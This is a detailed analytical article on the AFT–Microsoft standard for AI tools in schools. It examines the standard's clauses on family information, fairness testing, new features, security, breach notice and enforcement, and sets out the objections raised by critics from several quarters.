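Principle 7 is titled "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families", but its text never uses the word "consent" and gives parents no new right to approve or refuse an AI tool. The consent rule in Principle 2 covers only children under 13, and only where the law already requires consent. Parents of a 14-year-old who object to Study and Learn have only the rights that state law and district policy already give them.

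In the Laird survey, 72% of parents agreed that they should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools before anyone uses them, compared with 43% of teachers. A district could offer an opt-out, but it should first check that the product can exclude a single pupil, because Principle 4 provides for settings by grade, age and use, not by individual.

What families do get is information. Within 90 days of signing, the provider must produce:

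- a plain-language guide to what each product's main features do, whether they are on or off by default, and what controls administrators have
- answers to common questions about how the products work, privacy, safety, security and responsible use
- any other explanatory material that the provider reasonably considers appropriate

The provider must show its plans to the Academy and consider the Academy's comments in good faith, but the Academy has no veto. The provider must then publish the materials on a public website, send them to its education customers in the United States, offer webinars and review the materials with the Academy every year. Microsoft's deadline was 6 December 2026, and it published a guide four days early. Principle 7 says the information will be "accessible to all" but, surprisingly, does not require translations.

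A parent who knows which features are on by default can ask the school why it left a particular one running. But a product guide doesn't show which settings her child's school has chosen. The guide also isn't a binding promise by the provider, and under the text, families and districts can't bring claims for having relied on it, even though Microsoft's fact sheet lists this principle among ten "contractually enforceable protections for schools".

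A parent who wants to know what information a tool holds about her child will usually have to ask the district. A provider must have its own process for answering families' questions only if it is the data controller. Microsoft is a processor under the Standard, so it must give the district reasonable help in answering them, for instance through an administrator's portal.

### Accessibility, fairness and equal features

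Principle 8 requires providers to build accessibility features into their products: screen reader compatibility, keyboard navigation, captions for audio and video, text-to-speech, dictation, and translation support for English learners. On the signed text's line for an accessibility audit, Microsoft refers readers to its accessibility conformance reports, which are its own descriptions of how its products measure up to accessibility standards. Before buying a product, a district with blind students should still ask one of them, or a specialist, to try it.

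Providers must also test their tools on diverse student populations. If a tool performs "materially worse" for students of colour, students with disabilities or English learners, the provider must disclose the known limitations and present a plan to fix them before deploying it. Suppose a reading tool misidentifies 3% of the words that native speakers read aloud, but 9% of the words that English learners read. The company could still sell it after disclosing the gap and presenting a plan to close it. The clause sets no deadline for the fix. Principle 8 opens by promising fairness regardless of economic background too, but the rule on worse performance does not include students from poor families.

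The Standard's own privacy rules make the testing duty harder to meet. Microsoft may not use Covered Data to benchmark a model, so it can't compare how well its reading tool understood different groups of pupils last year. It would need volunteers, licensed recordings or synthetic voices, and synthetic voices may miss the accents the tool handles worst. This is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping children's recordings out of model development, but good fairness tests will cost more.

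All students on the same subscription must have the same features, and no student may buy extra ones, so a family could not pay for a better version of the tutor the rest of the class uses. A rich district can still buy a more expensive subscription than its neighbour. The clause also requires that everyone have every feature the district has paid for, which would conflict with the age settings in Principle 4 if read literally. The sensible reading is that features may differ by students' age within a district, but not by what their families pay.

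Under Principle 8, students, teachers and families must have a clear way to tell the provider about bias, accessibility failures or harm. The principle sets no time limit for a reply.

### The independent study

Within 12 months, which for Microsoft presumably means by 7 September 2027, each provider must fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. The safeguards against company influence are detailed:

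| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Choice of researchers | The Academy or an independent academic institution chooses them, and the provider may not select or remove them |
| Questions, methods and conclusions | The researchers have complete control |
| Publication | The provider may not delay, edit, suppress or prevent it |
| The provider's own experts | They may advise the researchers |

Most importantly, these terms would stop a company from withholding an embarrassing result. A company could still limit the study by underfunding it, because the clause sets no minimum budget. A small grant might pay for a survey of existing research but not for a trial in 40 schools. The Academy's role also raises a question about independence, since Microsoft is its largest funder. Letting a university choose the researchers would avoid that problem.

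The provider also does not have to supply any student data. The researchers may use public or licensed datasets, authorised research studies, aggregate findings that protect privacy, or synthetic data. To learn whether a writing tool gives worse feedback to English learners, they would probably have to recruit schools and get families' permission, which takes time.

That makes the deadline important, but its wording is ambiguous. The provider must "fund" the study within 12 months, which could mean paying for it or finishing it by then. Recruiting schools, collecting results and getting through peer review in a year would be very fast, so the more realistic reading is that the money is due by September 2027 and the findings will come later, perhaps after the Standard's first two-year term ends in September 2028.

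### Control over new features

A district may approve a simple writing tutor in September and find by January that the tutor can also message other students. In the Laird survey, 24% of teachers reported that AI had automatically appeared in an education tool they already used. According to Gecker, Google announced in August 2026 that it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many school students in Google Classroom, its software for managing classes. This applied only at schools that let students use Gemini products.

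Google has not signed the Standard. Principle 9 bars companies that have signed from activating new features "without notice and ability to manage settings" if those features involve new data collection or processing, new agentic actions or material changes in how the AI operates. This would cover the tutor's messaging feature but not a new colour scheme.

The "No Feature Creep" principle requires companies to give districts notice of new features and a way to switch them off, but the features don't have to be off by default. This rule is weaker than the principle's heading and its opening line, which states that educators, not vendors, decide how products evolve. Except where the stricter rules on agentic features apply, a company could email the district, turn on a new feature for every pupil and leave the administrator to turn it off. Sparks correctly summarised the rule as giving districts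 notice of new features and control over them, but that control depends on somebody in the district reading the notices.

Principle 9 also sets no notice period. The company gives notice under the district's existing licence and data terms, by email, in an administrator's portal or on a website. A notice on Friday for a feature that starts on Monday could satisfy the principle if those terms allow it.

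The Academy's checklist, however, includes an item for its privacy officer to "confirm the process for required 30-day notices". The same item includes an "initial feature-and-control review" with the provider. Principle 9 contains neither requirement. The most likely explanation is that the negotiators removed a 30-day rule from an earlier draft without correcting the checklist, but this is a guess. The Academy could argue that the checklist shows what both sides intended, because it is part of the agreement record. A district would have a weaker case, because the checklist describes the Academy's own preparations. A district can avoid this dispute by writing a 30-day notice requirement into its own agreement, along with a rule that new features for students stay off until an administrator approves them.

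## The September 2026 text: security, breaches and enforcement

Principle 6 and Addendum B set the Standard's security rules, while Principle 5 and Part II, the general terms, cover certificates, breach notices, remedies and the length of the agreement. Most of the security rules include numbers an engineer could check. The enforcement rules set few deadlines, and what a district can do if a company breaks the rules depends heavily on the district's own contract.

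### Security minimums

The National Academy for AI Instruction published the technical requirements as minimums for eligibility. These are the main ones:

| Area | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Stored data and backups | AES-256 encryption, a widely used standard, or an equivalent |
| Data in transit | TLS 1.2 or higher, the type of encryption that protects ordinary web traffic |
| Encryption keys | New keys at least once a year, stored apart from the data they protect |
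| Staff access | Only what each job requires, with multi-factor authentication |
| Departing staff | Access ends within 24 hours |
| Logs | A record of every access to Covered Data, kept for at least 180 days |
| Penetration tests | At least one a year, by an outside firm |
| Repairs | 30 days for critical and high-severity findings, 90 days for medium ones |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code on a phone. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the system and report how they did it. Suppose testers find on 1 March that a pupil can open a classmate's chats by changing one number in a web address. The company must fix a flaw that serious by 31 March. But Addendum B does not specify who rates the severity, and a "medium" rating would give the company until 30 May.

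Principle 6 is vaguer than the addendum. It requires encryption only "where encryption is applicable" and lets the Academy see test results on request, while the addendum sets minimum encryption standards and requires a summary within 30 days of each test. The addendum should govern on both points, because providers may not fall below its encryption minimums and because it sets a deadline for the summary.

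Much of this was already normal practice at Microsoft. In its April 2025 data protection addendum, Microsoft promised to encrypt customer data by default and to give staff access only when they needed it. The repair deadlines are a clearer gain, because Microsoft had previously promised to "promptly" fix problems that auditors found, without specifying a number of days.

The Standard also requires a tested plan for responding to incidents and a way for outside researchers to report flaws. It gives many of the rights to inspect this material to the Academy by name. A district that copies the clauses without substituting its own name may find that only the Academy can ask for the test results.

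### What the certificates show

Principle 5 requires five certificates or authorisations, but a company still working towards one may sign if it gives a target date. Microsoft's entries are in Addenda B and C.

| Certificate | What it shows | Microsoft's recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An outside auditor checked that security controls were well designed and worked over a period of time | Microsoft 365: renewed 30 September 2025, with a bridge letter through August 2026 |
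| ISO 27001 | The company has a working system for managing information security risks | Microsoft 365: expires 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 27701 | The company has a similar system for personal data | Microsoft 365: expires 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 42001 | The company has a system for governing its development and use of AI | No independent assessment yet for its covered products; target 31 December 2027 |
| FedRAMP Moderate | A cloud service meets the federal government's requirements for moderately sensitive data | "Not available for Microsoft Education Products" |

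The SOC 2 report is the most informative about daily practice, because the auditor tests whether the controls worked over months, not just on one day. One such report on Microsoft's Azure cloud covered October 2023 to September 2024. A bridge letter is the company's own assurance for the time since the last audit. The coverage of the one in the table ended a week before Weingarten and Smith signed. A new yearly report was probably due soon, so this may be only a gap in the paperwork, but the Academy's checklist requires the Academy to verify that certificates are current before it uses a product.

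The missing ISO 42001 certificate matters more because it is the only one of the five specifically about AI. If Microsoft meets its target, it will have the certificate for only the last eight months of the Standard's two-year term. The text does not specify what happens if Microsoft misses the date, but presumably the Academy could treat that as a violation and ask for a remedy.

The FedRAMP entry usually doesn't matter for an ordinary school district, because Principle 5 requires the authorisation only where a particular product, customer or use needs it. The requirement could still rule out Microsoft's tools for a school system that the federal government runs.

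Addendum B also has lines for COPPA, FERPA and disability law, but Microsoft's entries are its own assurances. For FERPA, Microsoft only refers readers to its data protection addendum.

None of the certificates proves that a company has obeyed the training ban. An ISO 27001 auditor examines how a company manages security risks and would not normally search its training data for pupils' essays. The certificates listed are for Microsoft 365, so a district should ask whether they cover the school tool it uses.

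Gioino reported that Microsoft faces "audit rights" under the Standard. The Academy can demand audit reports and review the records of how a company used the safety exception, but the text doesn't let the Academy or a district send in its own auditor. Microsoft's earlier addendum does let a customer have an independent firm carry out an audit if the law requires one that Microsoft's own reports can't satisfy. The customer must pay for everything, including the time of Microsoft's staff, so few districts are likely to do it.

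### When the 72 hours begin

A company must notify a district within 72 hours of becoming aware of a confirmed or reasonably suspected data breach. A data breach here means any unauthorised access to Covered Data, or its unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction. The first notice may be incomplete, but it must make clear what the company is still investigating, and the company must send updates.

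Microsoft's April 2025 addendum already included the 72-hour limit in an appendix on security, although its main notice clause has no fixed limit. The limit therefore applied to general products such as Word too, and PPC Land reported that it was still in force after Microsoft revised the addendum in May 2026.

The difference is when the 72 hours begin. According to Microsoft's *Security incident management overview*, they begin when the company officially declares an incident. Sharp (2026) pointed out in *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To* that this lets Microsoft decide when the period starts. Suppose engineers notice suspicious downloads on a Monday morning, and the company declares an incident on Friday morning. Under the Standard, the notice is due that Thursday, provided the downloads were enough for a reasonable suspicion. Under Microsoft's approach, it is due the following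 Monday.

Sharp also found that Microsoft's guidance lets the company withhold a notice if it believes sending one would increase the risk to other customers. The Standard has no such exception, which could occasionally cause problems, for instance if an early warning told attackers about a flaw the company had not yet fixed. But without the exception, a company can't delay a notice indefinitely on its own judgement.

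Under Microsoft's addendum, customers are responsible for keeping their contact details correct, so emailing an administrator who left two years ago could count as notice of a breach. The Standard requires delivery confirmation or certified mail for notices to the contacts listed in Addendum A, but that addendum applies only to the Academy, so districts still have to check their own contact details. They also have to tell families where state law requires it, because the company only has to notify the district.

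### The PowerSchool breach as a test

PowerSchool runs the most commonly used student information system in US schools. The company said it had more than 16,000 customers serving 50 million American students (Peetz Stephens, 2025, *What Schools Should Know About the PowerSchool Data Breach*). In December 2024 an intruder used a compromised login to enter PowerSource, one of the company's customer support portals, and copied personal information from the student information system. PowerSchool said it learned of the theft on 28 December.

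According to the law firm Proskauer, PowerSchool found out about the theft only because the attacker contacted it and demanded a ransom. PowerSchool paid, and the attacker sent a video that supposedly showed the data being deleted. In May 2025, PowerSchool (2025) reported that someone was trying to extort school districts with data from the same theft.

The dates below come from a filing with the Maine Attorney General, Langreo's *Close to a 'Worst-Case Scenario'* (2025), and BeyondMachines (2025), which reported the later findings of CrowdStrike, the security firm that investigated.

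| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 August to 17 September 2024 | An intruder has access to PowerSchool's network, as CrowdStrike later finds |
| 19 December 2024 | The breach begins, according to the Maine filing |
| 28 December 2024 | PowerSchool learns of it |
| 7 January 2025 | PowerSchool notifies the affected school customers |
| 29 January 2025 | PowerSchool notifies individuals |

The theft affected schools across the country. Proskauer counted statewide contracts in Alabama, North Carolina and South Carolina, and found that districts in at least 35 other states had notified families. PowerSchool said the theft exposed the Social Security numbers of fewer than a quarter of its registered students. Proskauer thought this could still mean tens of millions of people. A quarter of 50 million is 12.5 million, so a total that high would have to include many former students. That is possible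 because the thief also took records from schools that had stopped using PowerSchool.

PowerSchool could not have signed the Standard, which did not yet exist. Even if the company signed today, the Standard would not cover its student information system, which is a records database and not a generative AI product. The following discussion assumes that the same clauses had applied.

Under the Standard, PowerSchool would have had to notify districts by 31 December, a week earlier than it did. A district could have used that week to change passwords and prepare a letter to families before classes resumed, although a warning on New Year's Eve might have reached an empty office. The company was still working out what the intruder had taken, but the Standard allows an incomplete first notice in this situation.

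Two other rules might have made the theft harder or smaller. One requires multi-factor authentication for everyone at the company who can reach the data, so a stolen password alone would not normally have been enough. The other limits data retention, which should have left much less of former customers' data to steal.

The rules are weaker on detection. Addendum B requires a company to keep logs but not to review them. On 28 December, logs covering the previous 180 days would have gone back to 1 July, far enough to help investigators study the access in August. But the 72-hour notification period starts only once the company suspects something, so an intruder could go unnoticed for four months without the company missing the deadline.

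The Standard also has no rule on paying ransoms or providing credit monitoring, and it sets no deadline for telling families about a breach. PowerSchool notified individuals 32 days after it learned of its breach, which would not have violated the Standard.

The theft alone also would not have proved that PowerSchool had broken its contract, because a company can follow every security rule and still be hacked. A district suing for damages would have needed to show that a violation, such as missing authentication or late notice, had caused it a loss. Late notice would have been easy to prove, but it would have been harder to show what loss the one-week delay had caused.

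### Breaches after a contract ends

A company may also have to notify former customers of a breach, but Principles 9 and 10 differ on how long that duty lasts. Under Principle 9, it lasts as long as the company or any subprocessor holds the data or can access it. Under Principle 10, it ends two years after termination or when the company no longer holds any Covered Data, whichever comes first.

Suppose a district's contract ends on 30 June 2027:

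| What happens to the data | Duty ends under Principle 9 | Duty ends under Principle 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The company deletes everything by 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| The company keeps one flagged message in a safety file until 30 June 2031 | 30 June 2031 | 30 June 2029 |

If a hacker stole that message in 2030, the company would have to notify the district under Principle 9 but not under Principle 10. No clause in the Standard resolves the conflict. Its guiding principle of protecting students when in doubt favours the longer period, and state breach laws may require notice anyway.

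Sparks described this as a permanent responsibility, but neither principle makes it permanent. Both versions also leave a gap when a company discovers a theft late. If someone copied the data in October 2027 and the company found out in March 2028, after deleting its own copy, it could argue that its duty to report had already ended, even though the stolen copy would still exist. A clause would close this gap by requiring companies to report any breach that happened while they held the data, no matter when they discovered it.

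### Subprocessors

A subprocessor is another company that handles data for the provider, such as a firm that supplies an AI model. The Standard requires subprocessors to meet the same security standards as the provider and makes the provider liable for any breach they cause. The provider must publish a current list of subprocessors and let districts sign up for "reasonable advance notice" of new ones.

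A district may object on privacy, security or compliance grounds, and the provider must try in good faith to resolve the concern. If the district still doesn't approve, it can end its subscription for the affected product without penalty by giving written notice before the notice period ends.

Microsoft's earlier addendum gave customers almost the same right to leave. It also set fixed notice periods, which Microsoft cut to 30 days for AI subprocessors in May 2026. PPC Land reported that customers can switch off such a subprocessor until at least six months after the notice. These terms stay in force alongside the Standard, which mainly adds a formal chance to object and a duty for the provider to respond in good faith.

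Leaving may disrupt a district more than the word "penalty" suggests. Under the earlier addendum, a customer that rejects a subprocessor for one product in a suite must end its subscription to the whole suite. A district that gets its AI tools through Microsoft 365 could therefore have to replace its email as well. The Standard refers only to "the affected product", so the district could argue that it can drop the AI tool alone.

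### Who can enforce what

| Who | What they can enforce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Academy | The Standard itself | It must usually give the company a chance to fix the problem |
| The AFT | Revocation of a company's participation, and court action where applicable | The text does not list it as a separate party |
| A district | The terms it has added to its own agreement | Its remedies depend on that agreement |
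| Students, parents and individual teachers | Nothing directly | They must ask the district or the Academy to act, or use other laws |

Under the text, Microsoft must follow the ten principles only for customers that have opted in, so a district that does nothing gains no contractual right to these protections. The Academy would therefore struggle to enforce them for that district. Gioino reported Smith as saying that the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, even if the district took no action, but the text does not support this.

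The Academy could help a district that has opted in, because it can press the company even if the district has no lawyer to spare. However, the Academy has no duty to take up a district's complaint, and it would have difficulty recovering money for a loss that only the district suffered.

The district's own remedies include ending its agreement over a serious violation that the company has not fixed, and seeking damages. AFT's announcement quoted Mulgrew as saying the Standard "empowers school districts to end agreements and seek damages from bad actors". That is true once the terms are in the contract, but the Standard does not set an amount for damages or override a cap on them in the district's existing agreement. A district would have little reason to sue for money under a cap like the one in Anthropic's earlier school terms, which could be as low as $100 for a district on a free plan.

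The Standard also advises districts to specify which document controls if two conflict. Under Microsoft's April 2025 addendum, its data protection terms prevail over conflicting terms in the customer's other agreements. If a district added the Standard without changing that rule, Microsoft could argue that its looser clause on product improvement still applied. A sentence giving priority to whichever term protects students more would resolve such conflicts.

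Parents and teachers have a weaker position. They cannot sue under FERPA, and the Standard does not give them a right to sue either. In general, a person outside a contract can enforce it only if the parties meant to give that person a right to do so. A court would probably reject a family's claim, because Principle 5 sets out remedies for the Academy, the AFT and districts but does not mention families. The family could still point out that the whole agreement exists to protect children.

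The odd definition of "Academy" gives some individuals a slightly better argument that they can enforce the Standard. The term means the signing institution "including its students, educators, staff, and administrators". On a literal reading, a teacher at an Academy workshop is part of the Academy and might claim its right to enforce the Standard. The definition was more likely meant to protect those people's data than to let each of them sue Microsoft.

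### From an alleged violation to revocation

Suppose that in March 2027 the Academy suspects Microsoft of using students' chats to test a new model. The ordinary process would go like this:

1. The Academy raises the alleged violation, and both sides discuss in good faith how to correct it.
2. If a remedy is possible, Microsoft must complete it within a period that is "reasonable under the circumstances".
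3. If they disagree about whether a violation occurred, how long the repair should take or whether it is adequate, senior representatives from both sides must consult.
4. If a serious or repeated violation remains unresolved, the Academy or the AFT may revoke Microsoft's participation in the Standard.
5. Microsoft must immediately stop presenting itself as a participant.
6. The Academy or the AFT may announce the revocation, normally after giving Microsoft at least five business days to comment.

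The "reasonable" period depends on how complex the problem is, how much risk it creates, and how long the company needs to make and test a repair. As long as Microsoft has started on a repair and is working diligently, the Academy can't revoke the company's participation just because the repair is unfinished. This makes sense for software that many schools use, since a rushed change could cause new problems. But the repair period has no outer limit, and the senior representatives' talks have no deadline or neutral arbitrator. Gioino reported that Microsoft must fix security issues within a set deadline, which is true of the more serious penetration-test findings but not of violations in general.

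Microsoft can comment on the Academy's announcement but can't veto it. It must be accurate, leave out confidential information, and not present a disputed matter as settled. The Academy can skip the five days if it needs to speak immediately to prevent serious ongoing harm.

The company must also record its removal on its public trust page, with the Academy's or the AFT's statement. Every provider must maintain a trust page that lists its certificates, recent audit summaries and known past security incidents affecting education customers, and must update it at least quarterly. Smith told Gioino that the best medicine was "sunshine transparency", and the trust page is the clearest example of that in the enforcement rules. A district could use it to see a vendor's past incidents before buying.

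Revocation does not itself stop anyone from using a product. Microsoft's fact sheet summarises the rule as requiring providers to fix violations "or AI use is paused or ended", but the Academy can pause or refuse only its own use. A district's pupils would continue to use the product until the district acted. The direct harm to Microsoft would be to its reputation, and perhaps to future sales if districts came to require the Standard.

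### Court orders and lawsuits against the union

The Academy, the AFT or a district, as applicable, can skip the ordinary process and seek an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids particular conduct. They can do this when it is reasonably necessary to prevent or limit serious ongoing harm, unlawful use or disclosure of Covered Data, prohibited AI training, or a serious threat to students' safety or security.

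An injunction is probably the strongest remedy in the Standard for misuse of data. If Microsoft were training a model on pupils' essays, an injunction could stop the training, while good-faith talks could last for months and might not end until the training had finished. The district would not have to put a monetary value on the essays first, but it would still have to persuade a judge, and it would need evidence of what was happening inside the company.

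This remedy does not cover two promises, the information for families and the independent study. If a provider fails to deliver either, the Academy can use only the ordinary process.

The provider must also defend the Academy and the AFT if a district or someone using its product sues them over harm arising directly from that use. For example, if a pupil's family sued the AFT over dangerous advice from a Microsoft tool that the Academy had approved, Microsoft would have to run the defence and pay any final judgment or any settlement it had approved. In return, the AFT would have to notify Microsoft promptly, cooperate, and let Microsoft control the case.

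The union has good reason to want this, because it is lending its name to products it did not build. But the clause does not protect districts, which are more likely to face such a lawsuit. It also gives the company control of the AFT's defence in a case where the union might prefer to blame the company.

### The two-year term and the 60-day exit

The Standard's first term runs for two years from 7 September 2026, and both sides must agree in writing to renew it. Part II, however, leaves the length of the term to "the applicable service agreement". The two-year rule is more specific and probably applies to the Standard itself, while the Part II wording looks left over from an ordinary purchase contract.

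A provider can leave at any time before the two years are up, without giving a reason, on 60 days' written notice. The Academy can end the agreement early only if it shows an unresolved violation. Otherwise, it must wait and decline to renew.

The permanent bans and the other surviving duties would still bind Microsoft after it left. Terms that a district had already put in its own contract should also continue, because that contract is separate. The Standard confirms this for when the Academy revokes a company's participation, but not for when a company leaves voluntarily. A district would be safer copying the protections into its contract in full than agreeing to follow "the Standard", which might no longer bind the company a year later.

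Even copied terms end with the district's agreement, except those that expressly survive it. If Microsoft left the Standard in 2027 and a district's subscription came up for renewal in 2028, the company could offer its ordinary terms again.

### "Iron-clad" and "real teeth"

Weingarten called the Standard an "iron-clad privacy agreement with real teeth". Smith also told reporters it was important for the agreement to "have teeth", according to Sparks.

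The claim that the Standard has teeth is fair for a district that has added the terms to its contract. Such a district can ask a court to stop prohibited training, and can end the contract over a serious violation that the company has not fixed. But Microsoft's earlier addendum was also a contract, so districts could already sue the company for breaking it. The Standard mainly gives them more promises to enforce and a second organisation that can put pressure on the company.

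| Matter | Microsoft's earlier terms | What the Standard adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The customer | The Academy and the AFT |
| Breach notice | 72 hours from the official declaration of an incident | The clock starts at reasonable suspicion |
| Security repairs | Prompt repair of problems that auditors find | Deadlines of 30 and 90 days for penetration-test findings |
| Past incidents | Notice to affected customers | A public list of known incidents affecting education customers |
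| Changes to the terms | Microsoft writes each new edition | All parties must sign any amendment |
| Damages | Whatever the customer's agreement allows | No fixed sum and no higher cap |

"Iron-clad" is much harder to defend, because the company can leave the agreement in 60 days and has an open-ended period to fix violations. A district can reduce both problems by copying the terms in full and setting its own repair deadlines, if Microsoft agrees. It could also negotiate a fixed payment for each serious violation, so it would not have to prove what the misuse of a pupil's essay had cost.

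## Objections to the agreement and the replies, September to December 2026

Socialists, conservatives, parents and child-safety campaigners have all objected to the agreement. Some object to its weak clauses, some to who negotiated the Standard, and some to the fact that the agreement isn't a law. Others make the more basic objection that privacy terms don't show whether AI belongs in classrooms. A district can fix weak clauses in its own contract with Microsoft, but it can't change who negotiated the Standard or turn the agreement into a law.

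### The Academy's funders

More than half of the Academy's promised funding comes from Microsoft, which the Academy can accuse of breaking the Standard. Cassimeda made this central to her October article on the World Socialist Web Site, writing that Microsoft "bankrolls the union's own AI training academy". Anthropic, whose agreement the AFT (2026) announced on 9 November, also funds the Academy, so the Academy would have to act against a funder if either signatory broke the Standard.

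The objection applies even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a teacher tells the National Academy for AI Instruction in 2027 that a Microsoft tool seems to be building long-term profiles of pupils. If the Academy pursued the complaint and eventually revoked Microsoft's place, it would put the later years of a five-year grant at risk. It would also face the embarrassment of admitting that it gave the Standard, which it describes as "a seal of excellence," to the wrong company. The Academy would find it much easier to handle the complaint through quiet talks.

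The wider labour movement also has reasons to stay on good terms with Microsoft. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a blog's chronology, records that Microsoft's 2023 partnership with the AFL-CIO included a promise to stay neutral when affiliated unions try to organise workers. Unions value such promises because employers often campaign against unionisation. There is no evidence that this promise affected the Standard.

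Cassimeda also argued that Microsoft's wider schools programme aims to "bind a generation of teachers and students" to its products. She compared it with the Common Core, a set of shared school standards that Bill Gates told legislators in 2009 would create a large base of customers. Microsoft does have a commercial motive, since a district that trusts it with data is more likely to buy from it. But that motive gives Microsoft a reason to accept good terms as well as weak ones, and a ban on training protects pupils even if it also helps Microsoft sell software.

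The union replies that the funders do not run the Academy. In the July 2025 resolution *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, the AFT's executive council promised that the union would remain the "lead educational voice" and that educators would have "robust representation" on the Academy's decision-making bodies. Weingarten's statement that the companies had stayed out of the curriculum supports this reply, but it is evidence about training. Letting teachers try a competitor's chatbot in a workshop is easier than accusing the largest donor of breaking a contract.

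The AFT also told Gecker that the agreement requires third-party compliance audits. Outside auditors make the Academy's judgement less important, but the required certificates don't show whether a company has followed all ten principles.

The conflict matters least to a district that has added the terms to its own contract, because the district can enforce them without the Academy. But the district may still lack evidence, because the signed annual statement about training goes only to the Academy.

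Under the agreement, the company can't choose the researchers for the independent fairness study or edit their findings, but there is no similar protection for enforcement. The Academy could easily reduce the problem by publishing every annual statement it receives and the number of complaints it has handled.

### Whether members had a say

"No educators within the union voted on this deal or were even consulted," Cassimeda wrote. The first half of that claim appears to be right. The votes closest to the subject were on other questions:

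| Date | Who voted | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | The AFT's executive council | To endorse the Academy, two weeks after its launch |
| July 2026 | Convention delegates | To adopt a resolution on AI |
| July 2026 | Convention delegates | To re-elect Weingarten as president |

AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026) includes the AI resolution, "Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence". Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026) describes it as a commitment to limit generative AI. The AFT (2026) reported Weingarten's re-election at the same convention. Her talks with the companies had been public for two months by then, so delegates could have objected to the general approach. But Weingarten did not sign the contract until September, and approval of a general position on AI does not amount to approval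 of a text that lets Microsoft leave on 60 days' notice.

The claim that the union consulted no educators is harder to check. A task force of educators wrote the AFT's 2024 guardrails, and the president of its largest local union helped announce the Standard, but neither fact shows that classroom teachers saw a draft of it.

Unions usually ask members to ratify a labour contract because it sets their pay and conditions. The Standard sets neither, so the lack of a vote is less unusual than Cassimeda implies. Still, teachers had a direct interest in the text because it governs their prompts and lesson plans. Its ownership clause leaves teachers out, an omission they might have noticed if they had been consulted.

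### A private union and national rules

The objection from the right is that a private union should not set national terms for classrooms. The AFT represents its members, not parents or taxpayers, and it takes sides in politics. The convention that adopted the AI resolution also adopted one on mobilising for the 2026 elections and another demanding action to remove federal immigration agents from communities. A school board in a conservative town could reasonably ask why the union should help decide who studies the fairness of the district's software.

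A watchdog group took its complaint to Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz had already criticised both parties to the agreement in a letter to Microsoft, which the committee published. He objected to a media literacy programme for schools from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. He argued that the ratings were biased against conservatives, and he called the AFT a "willing partner" because it had licensed them for its members, their pupils and families. Microsoft then disavowed the programme, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Investigation Leads Microsoft to Disavow Support*.

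That episode shows that a committee chairman can change a company's behaviour without passing a law. Cruz has little time left to try the same approach with the Standard. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) write in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which will end his chairmanship.

The best reply to the objection is that the Standard is optional. Unlike a federal mandate, it applies to a district only if the district asks for it, so an elected school board can ignore it. A district may also reword the terms or adopt stronger ones. The data rules are not especially partisan, since parents of any politics may dislike a company training AI on their children's essays.

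In practice, the union could also influence districts that never adopt the Standard. "We want it to be an industry standard," Weingarten said, according to Sparks. If Microsoft removes a companion feature from a study tool to comply, it will probably do so for every school, because maintaining two versions costs more. Those districts would then use a product the union had helped to shape, but would have no vote on future amendments.

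Weingarten also presented the agreement as a gain for parents. "We want parents to have control of their kids' education," she told reporters. But the agreement mainly gives parents information, and it gives them no role in enforcement. The complaint that a union bargained for people it does not represent is therefore somewhat justified, and parents who are not conservative could make it too.

A state could set the terms instead, as Florida has done with a rule on AI in classrooms. Public officials make state rules, which can apply to every public school and vendor in the state. New York's Education Law 2-d, for example, binds companies whether or not they have dealt with a union. But protection then depends on where a child lives, whereas a district in any state can ask Microsoft for the Standard.

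State rules also face opposition from President Trump, who has joined the industry in pushing to block states from regulating AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026). Conservatives who prefer state rules to a union contract would first need to overcome that opposition.

The right is not united behind the AI companies either. On 15 September Weingarten appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Cassimeda wrote that Weingarten presented the Standard there, and treated the shared platform as another reason to condemn the Standard.

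### Privacy terms and learning

Fairplay responded on the day of the announcement with its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), in which its executive director, Josh Golin, praised the limits on data collection and the bans on training and advertising. But he wrote that the agreement avoided "the most important question of all", whether schools should use student-facing AI at all. For example, a writing tool could keep a pupil's essay secure but do so much of the work that she never learns to write one.

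Golin said there was "no evidence" that AI products teach children well and mounting signs that they harm learning. He repeated Fairplay's call for a five-year pause.

Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn, told Keierleber that the Standard was "a giant nothingburger" that did not address parents' concerns about well-being and learning. She became concerned when her son, then in fourth grade, told her that his classroom was phasing out physical books in favour of AI reading assessments. In 2025 she joined other parents in demanding a moratorium in New York City. For a covered reading tool, the Standard would limit what the company did with her son's results, but it would not stop the classroom from phasing out physical books.

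Clancy judges the agreement too harshly on well-being, because the ban on companion features addresses one of the clearest risks. She is right about learning, because none of the ten principles requires a company to show that its product teaches children anything. The independent study has to examine how products perform for different groups of students, so it could find that a reading tutor works equally well for all of them without testing whether they would have learned more from a book.

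Golin's claim that there is "no evidence" is too broad for a category that includes flashcard makers, reading coaches and open-ended chatbots. It's easier to defend the narrower claim that the benefits are unclear and that a school should ask for evidence about the product it plans to use.

Justin Spelhaug, president of Microsoft Elevate, the part of the company that works with schools, replied for Microsoft. He accepted that AI can hold students back when schools use it "in a casual way" without teachers' oversight. But he said it becomes "a pretty valuable tool in many scenarios" when it is used to explore and give context to what students are learning. If he is right, the benefit depends heavily on how AI is used in the classroom, which the Standard mostly leaves to schools.

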